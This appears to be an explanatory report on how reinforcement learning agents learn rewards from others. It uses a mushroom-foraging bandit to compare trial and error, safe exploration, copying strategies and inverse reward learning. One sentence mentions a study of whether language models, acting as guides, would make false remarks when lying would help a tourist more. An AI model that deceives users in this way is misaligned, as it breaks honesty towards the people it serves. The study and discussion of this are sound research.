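# How a reinforcement learning agent can learn rewards from others instead of by trial and error

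## The mushroom problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (a program, a robot, an animal) can learn from rewards which actions to take. In the standard version, the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well things went, and over time shifts towards the actions that have earned more. This means the agent discovers that an action is bad by taking it. People and many other animals avoid some of these mistakes by learning from others, and computer scientists have built methods that let machines do the same. Learning from someone else's behaviour, feedback or words is usually called social learning.

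*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) introduces the subject with a beginner at mushroom foraging, who doesn't know which fungi are delicious and which are deadly. Eating them to find out is risky, so most people would look for someone who already knows. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a shorter companion paper, starts from the same example but assumes that the forager cannot observe rewards at all and so has to learn from others. In the longer paper, the forager can learn first from an expert's advice and then from their own trials.

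### Nine mushrooms, eighty-four patches

In this world, an action is picking one mushroom. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns. Each colour or pattern is a feature, a property that many mushrooms can share. Each feature has a fixed worth, and the reward for picking a mushroom is the worth of its colour plus the worth of its pattern.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
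|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Red (0) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

This table is a reward function, a rule that assigns each action, in each situation, a number for how good its result is. Sumers and colleagues write it as R(a, w) = w·φ(a), where φ(a) is a list of ones and zeros that records which features mushroom a has, and w lists the value of each feature. With the features in the order green, red, blue, spotted, solid, striped, w is (2, 0, −2, 1, 0, −1). For a spotted red mushroom, φ(a) is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a reward of 1. The forager can see φ(a), since colour and pattern are visible, but doesn't know w. The rest of this report is about how to learn w or manage without it.

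The forager meets mushrooms in patches of three different mushrooms and picks one from each patch. The nine mushrooms can form 84 different patches. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. "Pick the greenest" is a policy. The table above isn't a policy, but anyone who has it can work out the best one, which is to pick the mushroom with the highest number in each patch.

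Picking at random earns 0 on average, because the nine rewards sum to 0. Always picking the best mushroom earns 1.75 on average. The best mushroom is worth +3 in 28 of the 84 patches, +2 in 21, +1 in 25, 0 in 6 and −1 in 4, for a total of 147, which is 1.75 per patch. Sumers and colleagues give the same figure as the theoretical maximum. An agent's regret is the reward it loses over time compared with some reference policy, such as the best one. A forager who picks at random for a hundred patches can expect a regret of about 175 compared with the best policy.

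A forager with partial knowledge can do surprisingly well here. One who knows the value of the colours but not of the patterns, and chooses at random among mushrooms of the same colour, averages 1.5, while one who knows only the patterns averages 0.75. These figures follow from the same weights and give a rough idea of the value of each piece of information, before considering where to get it.

Features also let knowledge carry over from one patch to the next. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with bananas in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*. An animal that has learned that ripe yellow bananas are good and rotten brown ones are bad can use colour to judge a banana it has never tasted. In the mushroom world, each mushroom appears in only 28 of the 84 patches, while each feature appears in 64. There are also fewer features than mushrooms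 to learn. The difference is small with six features and nine mushrooms, but ten colours, ten patterns and ten sizes would make a thousand mushrooms and only thirty features. Learning about one mushroom at a time would then start to look hopeless.

This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit. In a multi-armed bandit, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. In the contextual version, the options have features, and the payoff depends on them. The forager's pick in one patch has no effect on what the next patch contains. Sumers and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process (the standard model of a sequence of choices) cut down to a single step, to isolate learning what is good from planning how to reach it. A forager who picks a green mushroom wants that mushroom, whereas a driver who turns left may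 want the street on the left or something five streets further on.

An earlier version of the game, in the 2021 paper, had the same additive rewards and the same 84 three-way choices, but used coloured shapes instead of mushrooms. The mushrooms were introduced in 2022, when human volunteers played a guide who advises tourists. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) gave the guide's role to language models to see how they would choose when a false remark would help the tourist more than a true one.

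The mushroom world is small enough to check by hand, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it leaves out some of what makes real foraging dangerous. The forager cannot walk away, even from the four patches in which every mushroom is harmful. Two mushrooms that look the same always have the same reward, so there are no poisonous lookalikes. The worst mushroom loses the forager three points, and a single spotted green one restores them. A deadly mushroom would end the foraging, but a contextual bandit cannot represent this because, by definition, no choice affects what comes after it. Results from the mushroom world are therefore better evidence about how to extract information from an expert than about how cautiously to act on it.

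### What a forager can learn from

There are seven sources of information to consider.

- The forager can eat a mushroom and see what happens, which biologists call asocial learning.
- The forager can watch which mushrooms an expert picks; working back from such choices to the reward function behind them is inverse reinforcement learning.
- The forager can watch what happens to somebody else who eats one.
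- The forager can ask, for instance by holding out two mushrooms and noting which one the expert takes.
- An expert who knows that a beginner is watching can pick in order to teach, and this is a pedagogic demonstration.
- The expert can name an action to take, such as "take the spotted green one", which is an instruction.
- The expert can give information about the reward function itself, such as "blue ones are bad", which is a description.

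*Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026), a review of the neuroscience, distinguishes imitation (learning from others' actions) from emulation (learning from others' rewards). In one of its examples, a group of Adélie penguins waits for one bird to enter the water and follows if no predator appears. The first bird needn't know anything the others don't. Similarly, a forager can learn a lot by watching someone who knows nothing about mushrooms eat a striped blue one, provided the forager stays to see the result. When the result isn't visible, a choice is informative only if the person making it knows something.

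Choices and rewards also provide different information. Suppose a patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one, and a reliable expert takes the spotted red. From the choice alone, the forager learns that this mushroom is at least as good as the other two, but not by how much. They also don't learn whether any of the three is fit to eat, since the expert may have taken the least bad. If the forager could also observe the reward, they would learn that the spotted red mushroom is worth +1, but they couldn't infer anything about the other two from that number alone.

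Sumers and colleagues think few people would settle for evidence as indirect as an expert's ordinary choices if a cooperative teacher were available. That seems right for a human beginner, but it's less clear for a machine, which may have many records of people acting and nobody with time to explain. Language does have an advantage over watching, because an expert can talk about a mushroom that isn't there. A forager who only watches learns about a dangerous kind only when somebody comes across one.

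### Whose reward is it?

Someone might want to know an expert's reward function for two different reasons, and discussions often switch between them.

The forager wants to eat well and uses the expert's choices as evidence about mushrooms. The expert's preferences matter only so far as they reveal which mushrooms are good for the forager. By contrast, a household robot that learns from its owner is there to bring about what the owner values. The owner's reward function is the goal itself, and no further fact about coffee or laundry could make it the wrong thing to learn. The robot's case is the one that matters in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want.

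In alignment, the machine should learn the human's reward in order to maximise it for the human, though people often describe this as the machine adopting the reward as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that observes a person in the morning and correctly infers that the person wants coffee. The robot should make the person coffee without coming to want coffee itself. The paper therefore gives the robot one fixed objective, which is to maximise reward for the human, and the robot uses observation to improve its estimate of what that reward is. In the formal version, the human and the robot play a game with a single shared payoff, set by the human's reward function, which the human knows and the robot at first does not.

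The mushroom papers are motivated by alignment. Sumers and colleagues want people to be able to talk to artificial agents about their preferences, but their example is a tourist who wants a good mushroom. The mathematics doesn't distinguish these cases, because the same w determines what the expert knows and what the tourist receives. This is harmless for poison, since a fungus that kills the expert will most likely kill the tourist too, but it is a problem for taste, because the two may like different mushrooms.

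Suppose an expert agrees with the table about colours but has the opposite taste in patterns, so that striped is worth +1 and spotted −1. Given a choice between a striped green mushroom and a spotted green one, the expert takes the striped one, which is worth 3 to them. A forager with the original tastes who copies that choice gets 1 instead of 3. Over all 84 patches, with ties broken at random, a forager who follows this expert's policy perfectly averages about 1.08, compared with a best possible average of 1.75. That is still better than picking at random, because the two agree about colours. A robot that gathers mushrooms for this expert should follow the expert's policy, but the forager should not. Both could infer the expert's rewards perfectly, so a test of how accurately an algorithm recovers those rewards measures what the robot needs to learn but only part of what the forager needs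 to learn.

People seem to be alert to this. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) had volunteers collect coloured gems on a grid after watching two simulated agents, only one of which valued the gems as the volunteer did. When the researchers hid the gems' locations, 63 of 72 volunteers moved more like the agent who shared their values. But the volunteers already knew what each gem was worth and only needed to find it. A later stage, in which the gems were new and of unknown value, is closer to the forager's situation. There, 50 of 72 followed the like-minded agent in one round and 55 in the next. So most people carried over their judgement about whose tastes matched their own, but the tendency was weaker when they didn't know the gems' values.

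### Two meanings of "social learning strategy"

The phrase "social learning strategy" has different meanings in biology and computer science. In biology it is a rule about when, whom or what to copy, such as "copy when uncertain" or "copy the majority". Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018), in their review *Social Learning Strategies*, define such strategies as flexible rules that specify or bias when or how individuals should use social information. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, report that researchers have documented at least 26 of them.

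In the mushroom papers, a "strategy" is a way of getting reward information from another person. Sumers and colleagues list inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning (offering an expert pairs of mushrooms) as two such strategies. The neuroscientists Morishita and Suzuki similarly call imitation and emulation strategies, and in the same article they also use the word for copying when uncertain.

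A forager has to decide both whom to learn from and what to learn. Someone who copies the most successful villager whenever in doubt has a strategy in the biologist's sense, but must still decide whether to copy only the villager's choice, update their opinion of that one mushroom, or estimate the whole reward function. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm in its basic form has no rule for whom to watch. The engineer who supplied the recordings made that decision, perhaps without realizing it.

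The biologists' rules may themselves be learned by trial and error. Schultner and colleagues propose that people treat the number of others who choose an option as another of its features. On this account, the feature's weight rises or falls with experience and is added to the weights of ordinary features, much as colour and pattern add up in the table. In one of their six experiments, with 285 participants, the majority was a good guide for one group during training and a bad guide for the other. When the participants then saw new options, 92 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second followed the majority on their first choice. If the account is right, a forager who has never experienced the consequences of a mistake has little basis for knowing whom to trust.

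## What learning by trial and error would cost

A forager who has nobody to trust can still learn the values of mushrooms by eating them. How much harm this does depends on the worst mushroom. In the mushroom world, the worst one takes away three points, and learning alone turns out to do fairly little harm. If one of the mushrooms is deadly, the forager may well die before learning much.

### How a forager learns alone

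In every patch the forager can exploit, by picking whatever looks best so far, or explore, by picking something else to find out more. Suppose their first mushroom is spotted red and worth +1. A greedy forager, who only exploits, will now prefer spotted red to solid green, which they have never tasted and expect to be worth 0. Solid green is worth +2, but the greedy forager passes it over whenever the two appear together. Such mistakes can last. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a greedy player with three slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the player wins twice on the worst machine at the start, they keep playing it, because its estimate settles near 0.7 while the other two stay at the player's initial guess of 0.5. Mixing in some random picks helps, but these fall on options the player already knows to be bad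 as often as on options they know nothing about.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, explores more selectively. The lone forager that Sumers and colleagues simulated uses it.

1. The forager starts with a belief about each of the six feature values, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5.
2. At each patch, they draw one complete set of six values at random from their current beliefs, round them to whole numbers, and draw again if any value falls outside the range from −2 to 2.
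3. They pick the mushroom that would be best if the drawn values were true.
4. They observe its reward, which is its true worth plus random noise with variance 1, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and go on to the next patch.

If μ is the list of current estimates, Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances, φ the features of the mushroom and r the observed reward, the update in step 4 is

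μ ← μ + Σφ(r − φ·μ)/(φ·Σφ + 1), Σ ← Σ − (Σφ)(Σφ)ᵀ/(φ·Σφ + 1).

If the first mushroom is spotted red and its observed reward is exactly 1, φ·Σφ is 10, so the estimates for red and for spotted both rise from 0 to 5/11, or about 0.45. Their variances fall from 5 to about 2.7, and their covariance becomes about −2.3, because the forager now knows the sum of the two values much better than either value alone. The estimate for spotted red is 0.91 with a variance of 0.91, while the estimate for solid green is still 0 with a variance of 10. Ignoring rounding, about 39 per cent of draws will rank solid green above spotted red, so the forager is likely to try it before long. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less and exploration declines automatically.

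Generalising from features can also mislead the forager for a while. If the first mushroom is striped blue and loses the forager three points, the estimates for blue and for striped both drop to −1.36. The forager then expects striped green to be harmful too, though it is worth +1. They still have a reason to try it because they remain uncertain about stripes.

Without advice, the simulated forager's average regret over 25 patches was 12.14, about what a random picker loses in seven patches. The forager earned roughly 1.26 points per patch, against a maximum of 1.75. Advice lowers the regret, but the forager does quite well alone. Sumers and colleagues chose a setting in which learning alone is easy, and they note that noisier rewards would make it arbitrarily hard.

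### Why the usual guarantees need errors to be recoverable

*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) proved a bound on Thompson sampling's expected regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the bound.

But a logarithm never stops growing, so the guarantee allows the player to keep trying the worse options forever, though more and more rarely. This is acceptable if each try can do only limited harm, but not if one try can end the game. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) lists the assumptions researchers make to rule out this problem. Some assume that the agent is reset to a starting state from time to time. Others assume that it can get from any state to any other. In a bandit problem, it is enough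 to assume that rewards have a lower limit, as they do in the mushroom world.

A less obvious form is to judge the agent only from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents whose performance approaches the best still possible from their current position, in any environment that a computer could simulate. An agent stuck in a trap passes this test, since no policy would do better from there. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the capacity to bring about its own destruction, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever. The agent can never rule out that some neglected course of action is better, so it must keep trying everything, including whatever destroys it. The result covers a version of Thompson sampling for general environments.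 However, it concerns the limit of infinite time, and few designers need an agent that would succeed in every computable world. I take it as a reason to distrust this standard of success rather than as a forecast about any particular machine.

Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no way to know in advance which is which, so it can only guess, and it cannot undo a wrong guess. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would lack the same information. Any method that guarantees good results must therefore make some further assumption.

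### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose one of the nine kinds of mushroom is lethal and the forager tastes the kinds in random order. The lethal one is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so on average the forager tastes four safe kinds before it. The chance of surviving k tastings is 1 − k/9. The forager could stop after a few tastings and from then on eat only the kinds that did no harm, wherever a patch contains one.

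| Kinds tasted | Chance of surviving | Patches with a kind now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 33% |
| 2 | 78% | 58% |
| 3 | 67% | 76% |
| 4 | 56% | 88% |
| 5 | 44% | 95% |
| 6 | 33% | 99% |
| 7 | 22% | 100% |

Stopping after three means accepting a one-in-three chance of death in order to eat safely in about three patches out of four.

Small risks add up in a similar way. If each trial carries a 1 per cent chance of death, the forager's chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after 69 trials the forager is more likely to be dead than alive. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 trials, the forager would need to cut the risk per trial to about one in ten thousand.

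Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. The difference is large even for an agent that keeps getting safer. A forager might face a risk of death of 1/2 at the first trial, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Its chance of surviving 99 trials is 1 in 100, even though its average risk over those trials is about 4 per cent and the sum of the risks grows logarithmically, which would count as success in an ordinary regret analysis. If the risks were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, its chance of survival would stay above a half however many trials it faced. So the risk has to shrink fast enough for the sum to stay small, and a falling average doesn't guarantee that.

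### Ways to keep trial and error, and what they take for granted

Designers have several ways to let an agent learn by trial and error without ruining itself. Each adds something that "Heaven or Hell" lacks, so it makes sense to ask where that addition came from.

In a simulator, an agent can make fatal mistakes without actually dying, provided the program is right about what is deadly. To build a mushroom simulator, somebody has to enter which mushrooms are poisonous, and a forager who had that list wouldn't need the simulator. Simulation is more useful when the designers know how the world works but not how best to act in it, as with the physics of a walking robot. Resets require someone to put everything back as it was, which is easy in chess and usually possible for a robot arm in a laboratory, but not possible for a forager.

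Another option is to restrict which actions the agent may try. Russo and colleagues suggest allowing only actions whose expected reward is at or above some floor. In the mushroom world, a beginner expects every mushroom to be worth 0, so a floor of 0 would exclude nothing at first. An action with an acceptable expected reward can also carry a small chance of disaster.

Stricter methods start from a set of states known to be safe and widen it in small steps. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the example of a rover on Mars that doesn't know which ground is safe. Suppose a spot has a safety score of at least 5, the minimum acceptable score is 2, and the score can change by at most 1 per metre. Then everything within three metres of that spot is safe too. The rover may enter this ground if it can also get back, and its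 measurements there may extend the safe set further. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method, without violating the safety limit. It needs a safe place to start, knowledge of where each action leads, and a known limit on how quickly safety can change from one place to the next. Assuming such a limit is reasonable for slopes but doubtful for mushrooms, because a deadly species may look almost exactly like an edible one. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that if the actions known to be safe reveal nothing about the others, a learner that must stay safe can never try the others, and it loses at least a fixed amount in every round compared with the best safe action.

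A designer who already has a cautious policy can let the agent experiment and switch to that policy when the risk gets too high. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the total stays within a budget, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. SOOPER did better than rival methods on simulated benchmarks, and the researchers also tested it on real hardware. Its safety guarantee requires a cautious policy that really is safe, a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and a fresh start after each episode. The budget also limits only the expected harm per episode, so risk can build up over many episodes. If the harm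 is death and the budget allows a 1 per cent chance of it, the agent's chance of surviving a hundred episodes could be just 0.37.

The forager might also walk away, which the mushroom world doesn't allow. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a contextual bandit in which the agent can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward of at most 1 that may be arbitrarily negative. This makes catastrophe possible in a bandit problem, since one pick can lose more reward than all later picks could recover. Their agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar kind of situation, and it experiments only in situations close enough to that one. They prove that some such caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But abstaining teaches the agent nothing, and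 they also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar one, the agent has no safe way to learn and should abstain every time.

The forager could also test a mushroom by nibbling it. This works if a small dose of the poison does a little harm, soon enough to notice and in proportion to the harm a whole mushroom would do. It fails if the poison takes days to act or builds up in the body. Ordinary Thompson sampling wouldn't choose to nibble anyway, because it only picks actions that might turn out to be the best. Russo and colleagues give an example in which one action never earns the top reward but immediately reveals which of the others does. Thompson sampling never picks that action and tests the others one by one. A designer who wants the forager to nibble has to give the algorithm some way to value information for its own sake.

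### When trying things is still the better choice

Learning by trial and error can still work well where mistakes do little harm, as in the original mushroom world, provided the forager has enough patches left in which to use what it learns. Russo and colleagues point out that a gambler with time for only a few plays does better to settle for a decent machine than to search for the best one.

Sometimes there is no competent expert to copy. In the clinical trials for which Thompson devised his method, for example, nobody knows which treatment is better, so doctors have to try them to find out.

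Direct experience also measures the learner's own reward, which an expert's behaviour may not. A forager who perfectly follows the expert with the opposite taste in patterns loses nearly 17 points over 25 patches compared with the best policy. The lone forager lost 12.14, including the mistakes they made while learning. Copying a knowledgeable expert perfectly can therefore be worse than learning from scratch if the expert wants something different and no mistake is fatal.

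An expert's knowledge can also go out of date. If green and blue have swapped values since the expert learned them, a forager who follows the old policy averages −1.08, which is worse than picking at random. Someone who learned alone before the swap would have the same problem, unless they kept exploring. Russo and colleagues describe two ways to keep an agent exploring: base its beliefs only on recent observations, or gradually give old ones less weight. Either way, the agent never becomes certain and never stops experimenting. That is sensible when a wrong pick loses a few points, but when a wrong pick can kill, the forager keeps risking death for as long as it lives.

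## When to learn from others, and from whom

When a wrong pick can kill, the forager has a strong reason to learn from others instead of tasting. But copying has risks too. A villager may know no more about mushrooms than the forager does, may like different ones, or may have learned about them before the good ones became bad and the bad ones good. So the forager needs a way to decide when to copy and whom.

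### The rules that people and animals follow

The best-supported rules are about when to copy. One is to copy when learning alone would take a lot of time or energy. Kendal and colleagues cite experiments in which people, bees, fish and monkeys relied more on others as a task got harder. In one, people judged whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. They looked at other people's answers more often on the harder pairs, and also after getting information for themselves had cost them a lot.

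Another rule is to copy when uncertain. Adults who report low confidence in a decision are more likely to use information from others, and later analyses found that this improves their performance. Fish, chimpanzees and ants also rely more on others when they have no information of their own. Children who don't know how to solve a hard task will even copy actions that don't contribute to the result.

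Under both rules, a beginner among deadly mushrooms would copy nearly all the time. A machine could easily follow the second rule, because a Thompson sampler already keeps a variance for each estimate and could copy whenever that variance is high. But this rule fails when the learner is confident but wrong. A forager who has eaten ten harmless mushrooms and then finds a poisonous lookalike doesn't feel uncertain, so the rule wouldn't lead them to copy.

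The rules about whom to copy vary more in how well they work. Children prefer to copy people who are older, more popular or more dominant, and they prefer adults to other children even when the other child seems to know more about the task. Fijian villagers trust a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants. Chimpanzees watch high-ranking individuals and those that have succeeded at similar tasks. This is good evidence that people and animals follow such rules, but the rules may not lead them to the right individual, since someone skilled with yams may know nothing about medicine. Sticklebacks and chimpanzees also use a more direct rule, copying a behaviour because it brings more reward than their own, but this only works if the learner can see the reward.

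"Copy the majority" is probably the most famous of these rules, and Kendal and colleagues describe the evidence for it as somewhat equivocal. Theorists disagree about when it should evolve and what counts as a majority. Children and chimpanzees prefer an action that three individuals each show once to an action that one individual shows three times, which suggests they count individuals rather than demonstrations. People also consider whether those individuals got their information independently or from each other.

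Following the majority can be more reliable than copying one person. Suppose a forager must choose between two mushrooms, and each villager, judging independently, has a 70 per cent chance of picking the better one. The majority of three villagers is right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92 per cent of the time. If ten of the eleven just copy the first, they all agree but are right only 70 per cent of the time. A majority also magnifies a shared mistake. If the better mushroom looks worse, so that each villager has only a 40 per cent chance of picking it, the majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time.

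Schultner and colleagues point out that models of cultural evolution typically treat rules like these as specialised and independent of experience. However, Kendal and colleagues' review suggests that individuals switch between rules and use several at once. For example, how readily people change their minds depends on their own confidence, how many others they can see, and how many of those disagree with them.

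### Why adding copiers may not help on average

The ten villagers who copied the first added nothing to what the village knew. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that, similarly, most of a population can end up copying others without its members being any better off on average.

*Model 18*, part of an online series on simulating cultural evolution, reproduces his result with specific numbers. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 1, which determines how likely it is to leave offspring, and gains another 1 if it behaves correctly for its environment. An individual learner has a 50 per cent chance of finding the correct behaviour and loses 0.2 for trying, so its average fitness is 1.3. A copier loses nothing and adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. The environment has a one-in-ten chance of changing in each generation, and when it changes, everything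 the previous generation did is wrong.

Let q be the share of copiers and s the chance that a copier is right. A copier is right if the environment hasn't changed and the agent it copied was right, so in the long run

s = 0.9 × [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × s], which gives s = 0.45(1 − q)/(1 − 0.9q).

| Share of copiers | Chance a copier is right | Copiers' average fitness | Population's average fitness |
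|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 45% | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 41% | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| 83% | 30% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |

While copiers are rare, they do better than individual learners and leave more offspring. As they spread, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. They stop spreading at about 83 per cent of the population, where the two types do equally well. In the simulation, their share does fluctuate around 80 per cent. By then the population's average fitness is back at 1.3, its level before there were any copiers.

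So copying can help the population, but competition removes the benefit. With half the agents copying, the average is 1.35, and the population moves away from that mix only because each copier still does better than each individual learner. Someone who runs a fleet of machines can avoid this by deciding how many of them should explore.

Rogers' result holds under some changes to the model. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age classes, so that learners can copy older or younger agents, and pure copying still doesn't raise average fitness. More generally, culture raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Imitation also amplifies individual errors, and *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* compares a population of imitators to a herd that stampedes because one wildebeest is jumpy.

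The best-known reply came from Magnus Enquist and colleagues in 2007. In Rogers' model an agent can either copy or learn alone, while real animals do both. Enquist and colleagues introduced "critical learners", who copy first and try for themselves only if the copied behaviour is wrong. These learners outcompete both pure types. With the numbers above, a population of only critical learners would behave correctly about 91 per cent of the time. Its average fitness would be about 1.87, since its members would seldom lose fitness by learning alone.

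This works because a critical learner can tell when it has copied something wrong and survives to try something else. In the population just described, about 18 per cent of copied behaviours are wrong. If the behaviour is eating a mushroom and the forager checks it by eating one, a deadly mistake kills the forager before they can correct it. I think the reply to Rogers is convincing for most of what people learn from each other, but not for poison, unless the forager has a safer way to check.

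### A tournament of copying strategies

In Rogers' model, agents copy at random and never decide when to copy. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) compared more sophisticated strategies in a computer tournament that offered a first prize of €10,000 and attracted 104 entries.

Each entry was a strategy for agents in a population of 100. There were 100 possible behaviours, each with a payoff that changed from time to time. In every round, an agent made one of three moves.

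- Innovate revealed a behaviour the agent didn't know, together with its exact payoff.
- Observe revealed what one or more other agents were doing, with a noisy reading of the payoff. Sometimes the agent picked up the wrong behaviour.
- Exploit performed a behaviour the agent already knew and earned its payoff.

Every move took one round, so an agent could not earn a payoff in a round it spent learning. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, who usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together under many different conditions.

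The organisers hadn't expected copying to do as well as it did. Innovate took no more time than Observe and gave more accurate information, yet the best strategies learned almost entirely by observing. The winner, discountmachine, came first in both stages. When Rendell recoded it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. When the two versions competed directly, the innovating one could establish itself only when each payoff had about a 50 per cent chance of changing in each round.

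Copying won even though 53 per cent of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying worked because an agent that knows several behaviours normally performs the best of them, so anyone who watches it sees a behaviour that has already beaten some alternatives. When Rendell removed this filtering from the simulation, the copiers did badly.

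In the mushroom example, too, a villager can be worth copying without being an expert or trying to teach anybody. Suppose a villager has tasted two of the nine kinds, chosen at random, and now sticks to the better one. On average, that kind is worth about 1.17 points, whereas a kind chosen at random is worth 0.

The best strategies also kept learning to a minimum. They mostly exploited what they knew, and went back to learning when payoffs fell, which suggested that the environment had changed. The top two strategies also trusted old information less. If an agent learned i rounds ago that a behaviour pays w, they estimated its present payoff as

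w(1 − p)^i + m(1 − (1 − p)^i),

where p is the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 10 when the agent last saw it twenty rounds ago, the average is 2, and p is 0.05. The chance that the payoff hasn't changed since is about 36 per cent, so the estimate is about 4.9. A forager could treat an expert's knowledge in the same way if they knew roughly how old it was and how often mushrooms change. They usually won't know either very well.

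When Rendell tested the finalists in populations that used only one strategy, the ones that had done best in the tournament tended to have the lowest average payoffs. Strategies that learned only by observing relied on others to discover new behaviours, much like Rogers' copiers. If everyone used such a strategy, new behaviours could come only from copying errors. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, report that without those errors, heavier reliance on copying was associated with lower average fitness. But discountmachine still won without copying errors when other strategies were present to innovate. Agents that all run the winning strategy might therefore do badly if they can observe only each other.

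Copying also reduces the variety of behaviour there is to observe. Rendell and colleagues found that populations that copied a lot knew more behaviours but performed fewer of them, because everyone concentrated on the same profitable ones. A forager in a village like this would see people eat the same few kinds of mushroom and learn little about the rest, including whether people avoid a kind because it is deadly or just because something else tastes better.

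### What changes when a behaviour can kill

No behaviour in the tournament could harm an agent. Rendell drew the payoffs from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values, so the worst an agent could do was waste a round on something nearly worthless. Innovate also revealed a payoff without making the agent experience it, as if the forager could find out what a mushroom does without eating it. An agent's chance of dying was the same whatever it did.

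If Innovate meant eating an unknown mushroom, learning alone would be much more dangerous, and the case for copying would be stronger than the tournament suggests. Deadly mushrooms would also make the filtering more effective, because villagers who regularly ate them would die and could no longer be copied. *Model 18* similarly recommends eating what your neighbour eats, provided the neighbour isn't sick or dead. The filter works less well against slow poisons, because people can look healthy for years while eating them.

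On the other hand, copying errors would be much worse. In the main set of pairwise contests, an observer had a 5 per cent chance of picking up a behaviour other than the one it saw, and these mistakes usefully introduced new ideas. Suppose one of the nine kinds of mushroom is lethal and the forager copies someone who eats a safe one. If the forager has a 5 per cent chance of taking one of the other eight kinds by mistake, the risk of death is about 0.6 per cent. If that risk recurs with every pick, the chance of surviving a hundred picks is about 53 per cent. A forager who copies therefore needs to be very good at telling mushrooms apart, even if the person they copy never makes a mistake.

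The forager can also learn what to avoid by watching what happens to others. Liisa Hämäläinen and colleagues found evidence of this among wild birds in a 2021 field experiment with artificial prey. Blue tits and great tits learned about the prey's defences by watching other birds, and the population's preferences changed quickly when the researchers changed which prey was worth eating. The first bird to try a distasteful item survives, and the others can learn from its reaction. This is much closer to the forager's problem than the tournament is, though a bad taste is much less harmful than a deadly mushroom.

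### Working out who is worth following

Agents in the tournament couldn't recognise each other, so they couldn't favour reliable ones. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, study a learner that can tell its peers apart and observes their actions but not their rewards. Some peers may be experts, some may choose at random, and some may have quite different goals.

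The learner does its own Thompson sampling, which gives it a probability for each action, and keeps a running estimate of how often each peer takes each action. It then scores each peer by how well the two agree. Write own(a) for the learner's probability of taking action a, peer(a) for the peer's estimated probability, and c for a constant between 0 and 1. The score is

Z = Σ own(a) × peer(a)^(1/c),

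where the sum runs over all the actions. The learner scores its own policy in the same way. If a peer has the highest score, the learner takes each action with probability own(a) × peer(a)^(1/c)/Z, and otherwise it relies on itself. Mirzaei and colleagues derive this rule by minimising a quantity called free energy, which they borrow from physics.

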